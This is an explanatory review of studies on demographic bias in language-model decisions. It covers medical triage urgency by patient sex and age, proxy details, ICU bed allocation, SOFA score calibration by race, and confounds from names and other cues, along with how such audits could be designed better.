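A model can score two groups almost equally on average and still weigh a criterion differently for each. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented software developers against 16 projects, using every combination of skills, experience, price, reputation and other details. On average, having an Arabic man's name instead of a European man's changed the score by 0.001 of a point on a ten-point scale. But among candidates who matched the project perfectly, the Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 of a point. Among candidates who matched perfectly except for having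 too little experience, it raised the score by 0.045, because the model penalised inexperience less in candidates with Arabic names. These differences are tiny next to the 2.25-point penalty for inexperience, so they would rarely change who gets hired.

*Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk*, an older and less precise medical example, compared GPT-4's judgements of men and women with chest pain who had the same chance of coronary artery disease under European guidelines. GPT-4 rated the woman's risk higher in all five scenarios without a psychiatric illness, citing her greater age. When both patients had a psychiatric disorder, it rated the man's risk higher in 14 of 25 scenarios. The disorder apparently led GPT-4 to discount the woman's heart symptoms more than the man's.

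### The same headache at three ages

The largest differences of this kind come from an experiment on urgency. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) wrote a short message from a patient who has had a constant headache for two weeks that painkillers do not help. The patient also has blurring vision, feels nauseous most mornings and sometimes sees spots. Seven versions of the message differed only in the patient's stated age and sex, and three models answered each version 30 times, for a total of 630 answers. Each answer had to include a diagnosis, a severity score and one of three actions: go to the emergency room, make a doctor's appointment or manage at home.

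These are the shares of answers that sent the patient to the emergency room:

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |

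At 25, all three models sent far fewer women than men. Wong's abstract gives p < 0.001 for all three gaps, but the results section gives p = 0.011 for Gemini's. That is significant under Wong's threshold, which corrects for three comparisons, but would not be under one that corrected for all nine. Gemini's gap at 38 would be significant under either threshold.

The gap vanished at 65, but the evidence for this is stronger for Gemini than for Claude and GPT-5.4-mini. Claude and GPT-5.4-mini sent every 65-year-old to the emergency room, so a remaining difference could be too small to see. Gemini sent 90% of both the men and the women. If a woman's odds of being sent had been a tenth of a man's, it would have sent only 47% of the women.

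The average severity scores ranged only from 7 to 9 out of 10 across all models and versions, so an audit of severity alone would have missed most of the problem. The three actions are coarse categories, however, and many of the answers that recommended an appointment for a woman also called for urgent or prompt assessment. The 30 answers in each cell all respond to the same message, so they don't establish how these models handle headaches in general.

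### How far the diagnosis explains the gap

Wong attributes the gap to diagnostic substitution. For young women, the models tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is raised pressure inside the skull with no tumour, blood clot or other identifiable cause. For men, they more often raised the possibility of a mass in the brain. IIH mostly affects women of childbearing age, and doctors usually manage it in outpatient clinics, so a model that diagnoses it may be less likely to recommend the emergency room. Gemini never diagnosed IIH in patients aged 65, when it is rare in both sexes.

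Claude's answers about 25-year-olds fit this explanation best. Claude named IIH for every patient of both sexes, but for the men it also listed a possible mass in 96.7% of answers, and it sent them to the emergency room in the same share of answers. Among the 38-year-olds, though, it named IIH for 26 of 30 women and still sent all of them to the emergency room.

The other two models' decisions fit this explanation less well. Gemini mentioned a mass for 26 of the 30 women at both 25 and 38, yet sent none of them to the emergency room. GPT-5.4-mini named IIH for 20 of the 30 women aged 25 and for 16 of the 30 men, a small difference compared with the 60-point gap in referrals. It sent only two of the 30 women, so at least eight of the ten without an IIH diagnosis were not sent either. The diagnosis probably explains part of the gap, but something else must have contributed.

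Wong did not vary the diagnosis independently of sex. A researcher could do so by stating in both versions that a doctor suspects IIH. If the models still sent more men, the difference in diagnosis could not fully explain why.

Other experiments confirm that changing a patient's sex can change the diagnosis. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025), Krieger, Hameed and colleagues swapped the sex in 50 real patient notes and had GPT-4o diagnose each version 100 times. It was less accurate on the female version in eight cases, including one of an abdominal aortic aneurysm, and more accurate in three, all involving blood clots in the lungs or deep veins. In four of these 11 cases, it ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman.

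In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate. They wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. In 58% to 78% of the cases, the models' lists of five likely diagnoses for men and women differed by at least one item. But the researchers did not compare two sets of answers about the same sex, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation.

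### Whether base rates justify lower urgency

The models' defenders could argue that sex is medical evidence here. A doctor who ignored how common a disease is in women of 25 would diagnose less accurately. *Etiology of Papilledema in Patients in the Eye Clinic Setting* (Crum, Kilgore and colleagues, 2020) provides the best support. The study covered patients in a Minnesota county who had papilledema, a swelling of the optic nerve caused by raised pressure in the skull. Of the 42 patients who were female, obese and aged 15 to 45, with no signs of damage to a particular part of the brain, 40 had idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), compared with 12 of the 19 other patients. Crum and colleagues conclude that patients with the typical profile still need a scan, but perhaps less urgently if the swelling does not threaten their sight.

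The opposing argument is that urgency should depend on the worst plausible diagnosis until a doctor has ruled it out. *Idiopathic intracranial hypertension* (Mollan, Davies and colleagues, 2018), a set of British consensus guidelines, recommends an MRI scan within 24 hours for patients with papilledema, and imaging of the veins to exclude a clot. Patients who fit the typical profile still need the urgent scan, though others may need further tests. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension can itself cause permanent loss of sight.

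Emergency data support this caution. Knoche, Guelsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroimaging outcomes in suspected papilledema*, reviewed 225 adults in Berlin and confirmed papilledema in 124. Their percentages by sex make it possible to work out how often the cause was something other than IIH, such as a tumour or a clot:

| Patients with papilledema | Minnesota eye clinics, cause not previously known | Berlin emergency departments |
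|---|---|---|
| Female | 6 of 59 (10%) | About 21 of 85 (25%) |
| Male | 3 of 8 (38%) | About 23 of 39 (59%) |

The risk is clearly lower for women in Berlin and probably in Minnesota, but it is far from negligible. Knoche and colleagues also found that symptoms alone could not identify the patients who needed a scan. Patients with nausea and vomiting had roughly three times the odds of a cause other than IIH, and Wong's patient felt nauseous most mornings.

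Whether a lower risk justifies a different action depends on the costs of both possible mistakes. Suppose p is the chance of a dangerous cause, L is the harm of delay if there is one, and C is the cost of an emergency visit. The visit is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If delay does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary hospital visit, the threshold is 5%. Both sexes are above it in both places, so both should be sent to hospital. If the threshold were 40%, the Berlin figures would justify sending men but not women. But that would mean treating a delayed tumour diagnosis as only 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which is hard to defend.

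The young, obese women in Minnesota had a risk of about 5% (2 of 42), so either decision about sending them to the emergency room could be justified. But Wong's message did not include the patient's weight. A model that kept a 25-year-old woman out of the emergency room because she fit the typical profile was assuming that she was obese, one of the profile's main features.

The base-rate defence is therefore sound in principle but weak in this case. That doesn't mean the men's referral rates were right. Only one of the 225 patients in Berlin needed urgent surgery, and Knoche and colleagues suggest that an MRI scan within 24 to 48 hours may be safe for stable patients. Wong acknowledges that the experiment can't show which sex received the better advice without a comparison with clinicians.

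### Evidence that would settle it

The Minnesota and Berlin patients had already seen an eye specialist, whereas Wong's patient had only described symptoms. Better outcome data would cover everyone who reports this combination of symptoms and show, by sex, age and weight, how many have a dangerous cause and how many come to harm while waiting for an appointment. If young women's risk fell below any reasonable threshold and young men's did not, the models' different advice would be justified.

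Adding a scan result to the message would instead test what drives the models' decisions. The researcher could tell the model that an MRI and vein imaging yesterday showed no mass or clot. If the models send more men because they suspect a mass, referrals of men should fall and the gap should close. If the gap remains, the model is responding to sex in some other way. If the scan does show a mass, both patients should go to the emergency room.

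The message would have to specify the right scan, because a normal CT scan does not rule out causes other than IIH. In Berlin, a later MRI found such a cause in 3 of 61 patients whose CT had looked normal, and two of the three had clots. *Presence of red flags in patients with cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* covers emergency patients with headaches from such clots, and only one patient's first CT scan strongly suggested the diagnosis.

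Even if the gap closed, the model's original estimate of the risk could still have been wrong. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, show that researchers can mistake false beliefs about a group for dislike of it. Fewer than 7% of the economics papers they reviewed considered this possibility. To tell the two apart, Bohren and colleagues suggest varying how much information evaluators get, asking evaluators what they believe, or giving them accurate information. A researcher could therefore ask each model how likely a mass is in a man and in a woman, and compare the answers with patient data.

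There is reason to expect errors, because a model can learn a real difference between the sexes and exaggerate it. When Krieger and colleagues had GPT-4o invent patients with heart attacks, 93% of them were men, compared with about 61% in American data.

### Details that carry prognosis and details that carry status

A model can also treat groups unequally by reading urgency into details that are more common in one of them. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* tested 32 such details on 220 emergency records, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. For about three-quarters of them, the two versions led gpt-4o-mini to give significantly different urgency ratings on average. The paper treats all 32 as irrelevant to urgency, but their wording suggests otherwise:

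| Unfavourable version | What it could tell a nurse |
|---|---|
| Lives in an area with high poverty | Mostly status, once the nurse knows the symptoms and vital signs |
| Recently left jail and is struggling to reintegrate | Mostly status |
| Left hospital within the past two weeks | Prognosis, because the patient may have a complication |
| Has no insurance and delayed care because of the cost | Status and prognosis, because the illness has had longer to progress |
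| Works irregular night shifts and is often tired | Status and a possible symptom |
| Came by ambulance after transport delays | Possibly severity, and a delay in treatment |

A higher urgency rating for the uninsured patient could be a reasonable response to the delay. To test this, a researcher would need four versions of the case, with the patient insured or uninsured and with or without a delay. If only the delay changes the rating, the rating reflects prognosis. If the insured and uninsured patients get different ratings when neither has a delay, the model is responding to insurance status or to something it infers from that status.

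Arrival by ambulance is a harder case. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely than Black patients at the same urgency level to come by ambulance, and gpt-4o-mini treated ambulance arrival as a sign of urgency. Giving it the same weight for everyone would not guarantee fair results, because the model would still rate White patients as more urgent on average than equally ill Black patients.

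It can be correct to give a criterion different weight for different groups. If Black patients tended to call an ambulance only when they were very ill, ambulance arrival would be stronger evidence of urgency for them and should count for more. Finding the right weights requires data on how well the criterion predicts outcomes in each group.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, made this comparison with simulated patients, so they knew exactly what each detail predicted. They gave four models 80 scored examples and asked which of two new patients should have priority. Some details differed between two hidden groups but had no bearing on risk. Giving a patient the other group's values for those details still shifted the models' choices by 21 to 29 percentage points on average, while the choices of a simple statistical model fitted to the same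 examples didn't shift.

Wu and Xiao then made the same details predictive enough that the statistical model's choices shifted by 23 points. The language models hardly adjusted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices shifted by 24 points when the details were worthless and by 21 when they were useful. The shifts are nearly the same size, but only the one based on worthless details is an error. An audit like the one of the 32 details can't distinguish between them, because it measures how far a rating moves but not how far it should move.

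Three of the models relied on worthless details significantly more when the categories appeared as levels 1 to 4 than when they appeared as arbitrary letter codes. The models may have treated a higher level as greater need. Deprivation scores and income bands are also ordered, and they often differ between racial groups, so Wu and Xiao recommend testing them first.

### A full test for the last bed

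To test whether a better chance of survival helps a woman as much as a man when a model chooses who gets the last intensive-care bed, a researcher could make both patients 50 years old, so that age plays no part. One patient is always a man with a 50% chance of survival. The other is a woman in half of the cases and a man in the rest, with a stated chance of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Either patient would live another 20 years after surviving, and each appears first in the prompt equally often.

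The table shows the second patient's chance of getting the bed under each of four hypotheses, assuming that 10 points of survival add 0.8 to a man's log-odds and that there is no position effect.

| Hypothesis | Patient | 20% survival | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only survival matters | Man or woman | 8% | 31% | 69% | 92% |
| Constant preference for women | Woman | 17% | 50% | 83% | 96% |
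| Preference for women only in close cases | Woman | 8% | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| Survival counts half as much for women | Woman | 23% | 40% | 60% | 77% |

The top row gives a man's chances under every hypothesis. If survival counts half as much for women, the model favours women when prospects are poor and men when they are good, but each sex still gets the bed 50% of the time on average.

The researcher should compare slopes in log-odds, not percentages. If a model favors one sex by a constant 0.8 in log-odds at every survival level, the gap between women and men is 19 percentage points at 40% survival but 4 points at 80%, which looks like an interaction between sex and survival.

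Slopes can also differ because the model is less certain about one group, which weakens the effect of every criterion. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2010) describes a related problem in hiring, where employers may expect one group to vary more in what the application leaves out. This can make it look as if employers discriminate, even when both groups list identical qualifications. Neumark varies the qualifications across applications to correct for the difference. In the bed experiment, the researcher could also vary the expected years of life. If survival and expected years of life both count half as much for women, the model may be less certain about women, but if only survival does, the model is applying that criterion unequally.

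Such a test needs many different cases. With 100 cases in each of the eight combinations of sex and survival, the standard error of the difference between the slopes is about 0.1, which is small enough to detect a slope of 0.4 for women against 0.8 for men. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 would take nearly nine times as many cases.

Stating survival as a percentage tests only how much weight the model gives it. To test whether the model estimates survival differently for men and women, the researcher would replace the percentage with blood pressure, oxygen levels and test results, and ask for an estimate of survival along with the choice. If the slopes match when the percentage is given but differ when the model estimates it, the model gives survival equal weight but estimates it differently for men and women. The researcher could then compare those estimates with the survival of real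 patients who had the same findings.

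## Real patient records and what happened to the patients

Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek often rated women with chest pain less urgent than men with the same record. Their test can't show whether the model underrated the women or overrated the men. Hospital records can help because they show what happened to the patient afterward. If the patient went into intensive care six hours later, the lower rating was dangerous. If the patient went home with indigestion, the higher rating took a treatment room from someone else. Researchers can use these outcomes to judge whether a change in priority was harmful or helpful.

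### Pairs in which one patient got worse

Philip Jarrett and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in October 2026. According to UT Southwestern Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The two patients in each pair were about equally ill on arrival, but only one later deteriorated. Three open models had to predict which one would deteriorate and say who should go first. With only neutral clinical information, all three did well above chance.

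The researchers then added one detail at a time to the summary of the patient who would get worse. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail:

- Frequent emergency visits moved priority away from the patient who later deteriorated in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons.
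- A psychiatric history did the same in up to 9.5%.
- Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

Young and Matthews, summarising the same experiment, also list homelessness, age and substance use among the harmful details. The models differed a good deal, and the percentages above are the highest any of them reached.

Those percentages count only the choices that moved away from the deteriorating patient. As with flip rates, some choices may have moved the other way, so the net loss of accuracy could be smaller.

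The result for race is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. The models that Wang and colleagues tested rated Black patients as slightly more urgent than white patients. If the label always goes on the patient who is about to deteriorate, as Alexander describes, this preference improves the model's answers. It would make them worse if the other patient were labeled Black, so a full test has to put the label on each patient in turn.

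### Whether the added detail was evidence

Calling the changes harmful also assumes that the inserted detail has no bearing on the patient's risk. The outcome comes from the original record, and the researchers added the detail afterwards. If they had added a normal heart scan from that morning, a model would have been right to give the patient lower priority, but the researchers would have counted this as harm because the real patient got worse.

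The frequent-visitor result therefore shows a mistake only if frequent visitors are at least as likely to deteriorate as other patients with the same symptoms and vital signs. They might be less likely to deteriorate if many come with minor problems, or more likely if several chronic illnesses keep bringing them back. A researcher could settle this with hospital records, which include real frequent visitors, by comparing how often those patients and similar ones with few visits got worse.

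Jarrett and colleagues also compared two wordings of the same idea, and the stigmatising one did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This rules out the possibility that the models were merely reacting to extra text. But in the examples that UT Southwestern Medical Center gives, the paired wordings state different facts. "Established patient with multiple chronic conditions" gives a medical reason for concern, while "17 visits in the past 12 months" gives only a count. Another pair contrasts a patient on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction with one who injected heroin that day. These facts also differ, but recent injecting is, if anything, a reason to worry more, so it is hard to defend lowering that patient's priority.

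### Doubt and blame in the notes

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed only how the notes described the patient, keeping the vital signs and test results identical. They wrote a neutral case each for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition that no laboratory test can confirm. They then swapped in up to 21 phrases that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a man who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans for 128 versions of each patient that differed in details such as name, age, sex and race.

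All nine models tended towards less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single phrase caused a significant shift, and more phrases caused larger shifts. Phrases expressing doubt affected treatment most, and fibromyalgia patients were the worst affected, perhaps because their notes contain no test result to counter the doubt. The wording had a much larger effect than any demographic detail.

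That last comparison is somewhat lopsided, because it sets as many as 21 phrases against a name or a word for the patient's race. Some of the swaps also change the facts. For example, a patient who "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed becomes one who "frequently overuses" it. The cases are invented, so there are no outcomes. The scoring gives the highest score to the most intensive plan, which for sickle cell disease is the largest opioid dose, so a lower score does not always mean worse care.

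Letting the models reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having a model rewrite the notes in neutral language before deciding helped less.

Clinicians may use phrases that express doubt about a patient more often for some groups than for others. Beach and colleagues (2025), whom Huang and colleagues cite, found racial bias in how clinicians judge patients' credibility in medical records. If these phrases are more common in Black patients' notes, a model that lowers a patient's priority in response to them will do so more often for Black patients, even if it ignores race. Changing the race in a note would not reveal this, because both versions would contain the same phrase.

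### Measuring nurses' bias through a model

Researchers can also use a language model to look for bias in the people who write the records. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, Mistral NeMo, to predict the urgency levels that triage nurses in Bordeaux had assigned. They used half of 144,888 adult visits for training and the other half for testing. The model's weighted kappa with the nurses was 0.72, within the range of 0.61 to 0.81 that the researchers cite for agreement between human experts. A second model then rewrote each test record with the patient's sex swapped, and the trained model rated both versions.

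The rating changed in 8.4% of the Bordeaux pairs. On balance, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get the less urgent level (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). When the researchers repeated the procedure on the Boston records, 28% of ratings changed and the net difference was 2.2 points.

These net figures combine swaps in both directions, which cancels out most effects of the rewriting. Changing male patients to female made ratings less urgent by a net 1.3 points, and changing female patients to male made them more urgent by a net 0.8. If rewriting alone made every rating about 0.25 points less urgent, the effect of sex would be about 1.05 points in each direction.

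Editing can have a much larger effect than this. When the researchers changed the patient's sex in the notes but not in the separate field for it, ratings became more urgent by 10 to 12 points, whether the patient was originally male or female. A preference for one sex would have moved the ratings in opposite directions, so the model was probably reacting to the contradiction in the records.

The best evidence that the 1.1-point gap came from the nurses is that it varied with the nurse's sex. It appeared in patients seen by female nurses and was close to zero in those seen by male nurses. The model was given the nurse's sex, but an arbitrary error would be unlikely to vary with it. The estimate for male nurses is less precise because there were only about 15,000 records from them, against 53,000 from female nurses.

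But nurses also see things they do not write down. If men tended to look paler or more distressed than women with the same notes, nurses had good reason to rate the men as more urgent, and the model would have learned to attribute the difference to sex. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that comparing two versions of one case rules out any difference in how ill men and women are. It rules out differences in the recorded facts, but the model may have picked up unrecorded differences during training, which would again be omitted-variable bias.

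The researchers acknowledge that the notes leave out tone of voice and visible distress. They propose that clinicians rate the swapped notes without knowing the patient's real sex. Outcomes would help too, because if women at level 3 later deteriorated more often than men at level 3, that would suggest that nurses had been underrating the urgency of women's cases.

### An accepted criterion, badly measured

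A model can apply an accepted criterion exactly, ignore race and still treat Black patients worse, if the number it relies on is less accurate for them.

The best-known case involves an older kind of algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it predicted patients' future costs rather than how ill they were. The health system spends less on Black patients at the same level of illness because they have less access to care.

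Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

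The Emergency Severity Index has a similar weakness, because its lower three levels depend on how many kinds of resources a patient will need. If doctors order fewer tests for one group's abdominal pain, a model that predicts resources accurately will rate that group as less urgent.

Survival, the most widely accepted criterion for intensive care, has its own measurement problem. American hospitals' plans for a shortage mostly estimate it with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. A higher total means a worse outlook and lower priority. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, checked it against 111,885 intensive-care admissions at 118 hospitals. These are the results under a priority system developed in Pennsylvania:

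| Priority (SOFA score) | Share of white patients | Share of Black patients | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–5) | 68.0% | 66.9% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 2 (6–8) | 19.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| 3 (9–11) | 8.2% | 8.4% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 4 (12 or more) | 3.9% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Black and white patients are spread almost identically across the four priorities, so an audit that compared only those shares would find little wrong. But among patients with top priority at the same hospital, Black patients had 35% lower odds of dying than white patients. In a severe shortage, only patients with top priority would get beds, and some Black patients with a score of 6 would miss out even though they were as likely to survive as white patients with a score of 5. Among patients with third priority, Black patients died slightly more often, though that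 difference could be chance.

The kidney score accounts for part of the problem. It relies largely on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and Black patients have higher average creatinine levels than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. At the same kidney score, Black patients had 9% lower odds of dying than white patients.

In the paired-choice model, an error like this has the same effect as a group preference, even when g is zero. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient each have a 70% chance of survival, but the score implies 65% for the Black patient. With b = 0.8 and no position effect, a model that relies on the score gives the Black patient the bed only 40% of the time. Swapping the race labels does not change the model's choices, because each patient's score stays the same.

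Tests that match patients on their scores have the reverse problem. A model that favoured a Black patient over a patient of another race with the same SOFA score would look biased, but it might be estimating survival more accurately than the score does. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the size of the preference with the difference in actual survival between such patients.

Other research on severity scores mostly agrees. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites an analysis of 166,751 intensive-care patients in which SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found higher SOFA scores in Black patients with COVID-19 but no significant difference in deaths. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource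 Prioritization* covered 498 patients during a COVID-19 surge and found that Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group.

A revised score, SOFA-2, seems to do better on race. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found only modest differences in calibration (how well predicted deaths match actual ones) between racial groups, as recorded by the hospital. But women's odds of dying were about 13% higher than predicted and men's about 9% lower, so a woman generally had a worse outlook than a man with the same score. A common measure of accuracy misses this difference, because within each sex the score ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 77% of the time.

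The largest error affected the 14% of patients whose race was unknown. Their odds of dying were nearly twice what the score predicted, possibly because staff had less chance to ask the sickest patients about their race. An audit that drops patients with no recorded race would miss this error.

### Triage tools already in use

Most triage tools in hospitals are not language models, and there is little evidence on how they affect different groups. The largest evaluation is of the decision aid for nurses that Cheng En Xi described, which is not a language model, according to JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* The evaluation covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments, according to iatroX. After the departments introduced the tool, nurses correctly identified 83.1% of critical-care patients, up from 78.8%, and the median wait for an initial care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

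An overall improvement of that size could hide a loss for some patients. If one group makes up a fifth of critical-care patients, its figure could fall by 5 points and the overall figure could still reach 83.1%, as long as everyone else's rose by 6.6 points.

*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) is a study of equity in a deployment at several sites. Three of the seven researchers list Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company, among their affiliations. *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, a webinar announcement in Becker's Hospital Review, credits the tool with detecting severe illness more accurately, "especially for marginalized groups". It gives no figures by group, so it is weak evidence.

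Reviews of the wider field add little. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that AI triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. They stress that their equity findings are projections that depend on assumptions, not observed results. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* also lists equity among the main gaps in the evidence.

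### When treatment changes the outcome

Outcomes are an imperfect standard because treatment changes them. A nurse who correctly spots a dangerous infection gets the patient antibiotics within the hour, and the patient recovers. The records then make it look as if the patient never needed to go first.

The error can favour either group. Suppose everyone in groups X and Y has a 20% risk of deteriorating, and prompt treatment halves that risk. If 90% of X and 50% of Y get prompt treatment, 11% of X and 15% of Y deteriorate, so Y appears to have been sicker on arrival. If the researcher instead counts admissions to intensive care, and doctors are slower to admit patients from Y, Y may appear healthier.

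This problem arose in Miller and colleagues' study. Doctors gave full treatment, with no limits such as a do-not-resuscitate order, in 94.4% of Black patients' admissions and 90.3% of white patients'. This difference alone could have lowered deaths among Black patients. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only patients who received full treatment, and the racial difference in the score's predictions remained.

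Outcomes also depend on luck, so a single bad outcome is little evidence of a mistake. A patient with a 5% risk may deteriorate while one with a 40% risk recovers, but a model that chose the higher-risk patient still made the better decision. Over thousands of pairs, the effects of luck average out.

Even perfect predictions of who will deteriorate would not be enough to decide who should get the last intensive-care bed. A hospital that wants to save the most lives also needs to know how much the bed would improve each patient's chance of survival. A patient whose chance would rise from 10% to 60% gains more than one whose chance would rise from 70% to 90%, although the second is more likely to leave alive. No record shows how a patient would fare both with and without the bed, because each patient either got it or did not. Hospitals that broke ties by lottery would produce some of the missing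 data, since only chance would determine which of the tied patients got a bed.

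## How names, wording and option order create false differences

Researchers can accidentally create a difference between groups through the names they choose, a stray phrase in a patient's description or the order in which they list the patients. This can make a language model look biased even if it has no preference between the groups.

### What a name suggests besides race

Researchers often use names as a cue for race because names look natural in a patient's record. But people and models also infer other things from names, such as class and origin. If a model gives priority to patients who seem poor, and it associates the name DeShawn Jackson with poverty, a test that uses this name will seem to show a preference for Black patients even if the model gives no weight to race itself.

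The strength of these associations varies greatly between models. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had four models make hiring, lending and triage decisions about invented people whose files differed only in the name. They used 30 names, five for each sex in three groups (White, Black and Hispanic). They also showed the names without any file to ten volunteers and a partly different set of four models, all of whom identified the intended race every time. One model rated 93% of the Black names as lower status, while another, Qwen, rated none of them as lower status. The volunteers did so in 56% of their ratings. No volunteer or model rated a White name as lower status.

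Suppose two models give no weight to race itself, but both add 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing any patient whose name they associate with lower status. The first makes that association for 93% of Black names and no White names, so it chooses a Black patient over an otherwise identical White patient 59% of the time. The second never makes the association, so it chooses each patient 50% of the time. The first model applies a stereotype to Black patients, which is a fault, but a different one from giving weight to race itself.

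The volunteers assumed that a person with a Hispanic name was born abroad in 95% of ratings, and never assumed this for the other names. In triage, being born abroad could suggest a language barrier and an incomplete medical history. Morla and colleagues therefore do not interpret any result for Hispanic names as an effect of race.

How easy a name is to pronounce could also affect a model's decisions. The models ranked the groups in a statistically reliable order in four hiring comparisons but in none of the triage comparisons. In those four, White men's names came last by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The volunteers also found White men's names the second hardest to pronounce, with Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest. When Morla and colleagues removed everyone called Schroeder, White men still came last in three of the four comparisons, and the gap grew in two. Pronunciation is therefore an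 unlikely explanation, but five names per group are too few to separate the effect of the group from that of particular names.

A model that associates a name with high status does not necessarily act on that association. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames. When the models had to guess status, Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. Yet it gave almost the same scores to otherwise identical applicants for jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Across the eight models, the strength of the association did not predict how much surnames affected decisions, though eight models are too few to rule out a link. The applicants' files also contained plenty of relevant evidence, so surnames had less room to affect the decision than they would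 in a choice between two tied patients.

Abdullah X also included rare surnames with no particular class association as a placebo. If elite and rare surnames have the same effect, unfamiliarity can explain it. A file with no name is a poor substitute for this check. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower when their surname was visible, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. A researcher who compared only common surnames with nameless files could have mistaken this overall drop for prejudice against ordinary Chileans.

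### When the verdict depends on the cue

A researcher can also signal race with an explicit label, a dialect or a patient's earlier conversations with the model. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether these cues all lead to the same conclusion about bias, using 14.8 million prompts and three models. The prompts asked for advice about health, salaries or the law, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex.

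The researchers measured how far each cue moved the answer to each prompt from the answer without any cue. They then correlated these shifts between pairs of cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues changed the answers in the same pattern across prompts.

| Cues compared, for users of the same race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
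| Earlier conversations and other cues | About 0.7 |
| African American dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

Swapping one list of names for another does little to test whether a result holds up, because the lists give almost identical results. The type of cue mattered more than the race it was meant to signal. Shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the cue type was the same, but shifts for users of the same race correlated at only 0.66 when the cue type differed.

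Which race got the more favourable response also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced reliable differences in opposite directions. The result from a single cue differed from the majority result 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for sex. These figures measure disagreement between tests rather than error, because the majority may be wrong.

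Part of the explanation is that models often fail to infer race from names or dialect. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from explicit labels, about 10% from dialect and 9% to 36% from names, depending on the list of names. Morla and colleagues' models recognised every name, but they saw full names, such as Jamal Washington, on their own. Tonneau and colleagues put first names inside a longer prompt and let the models answer "unknown".

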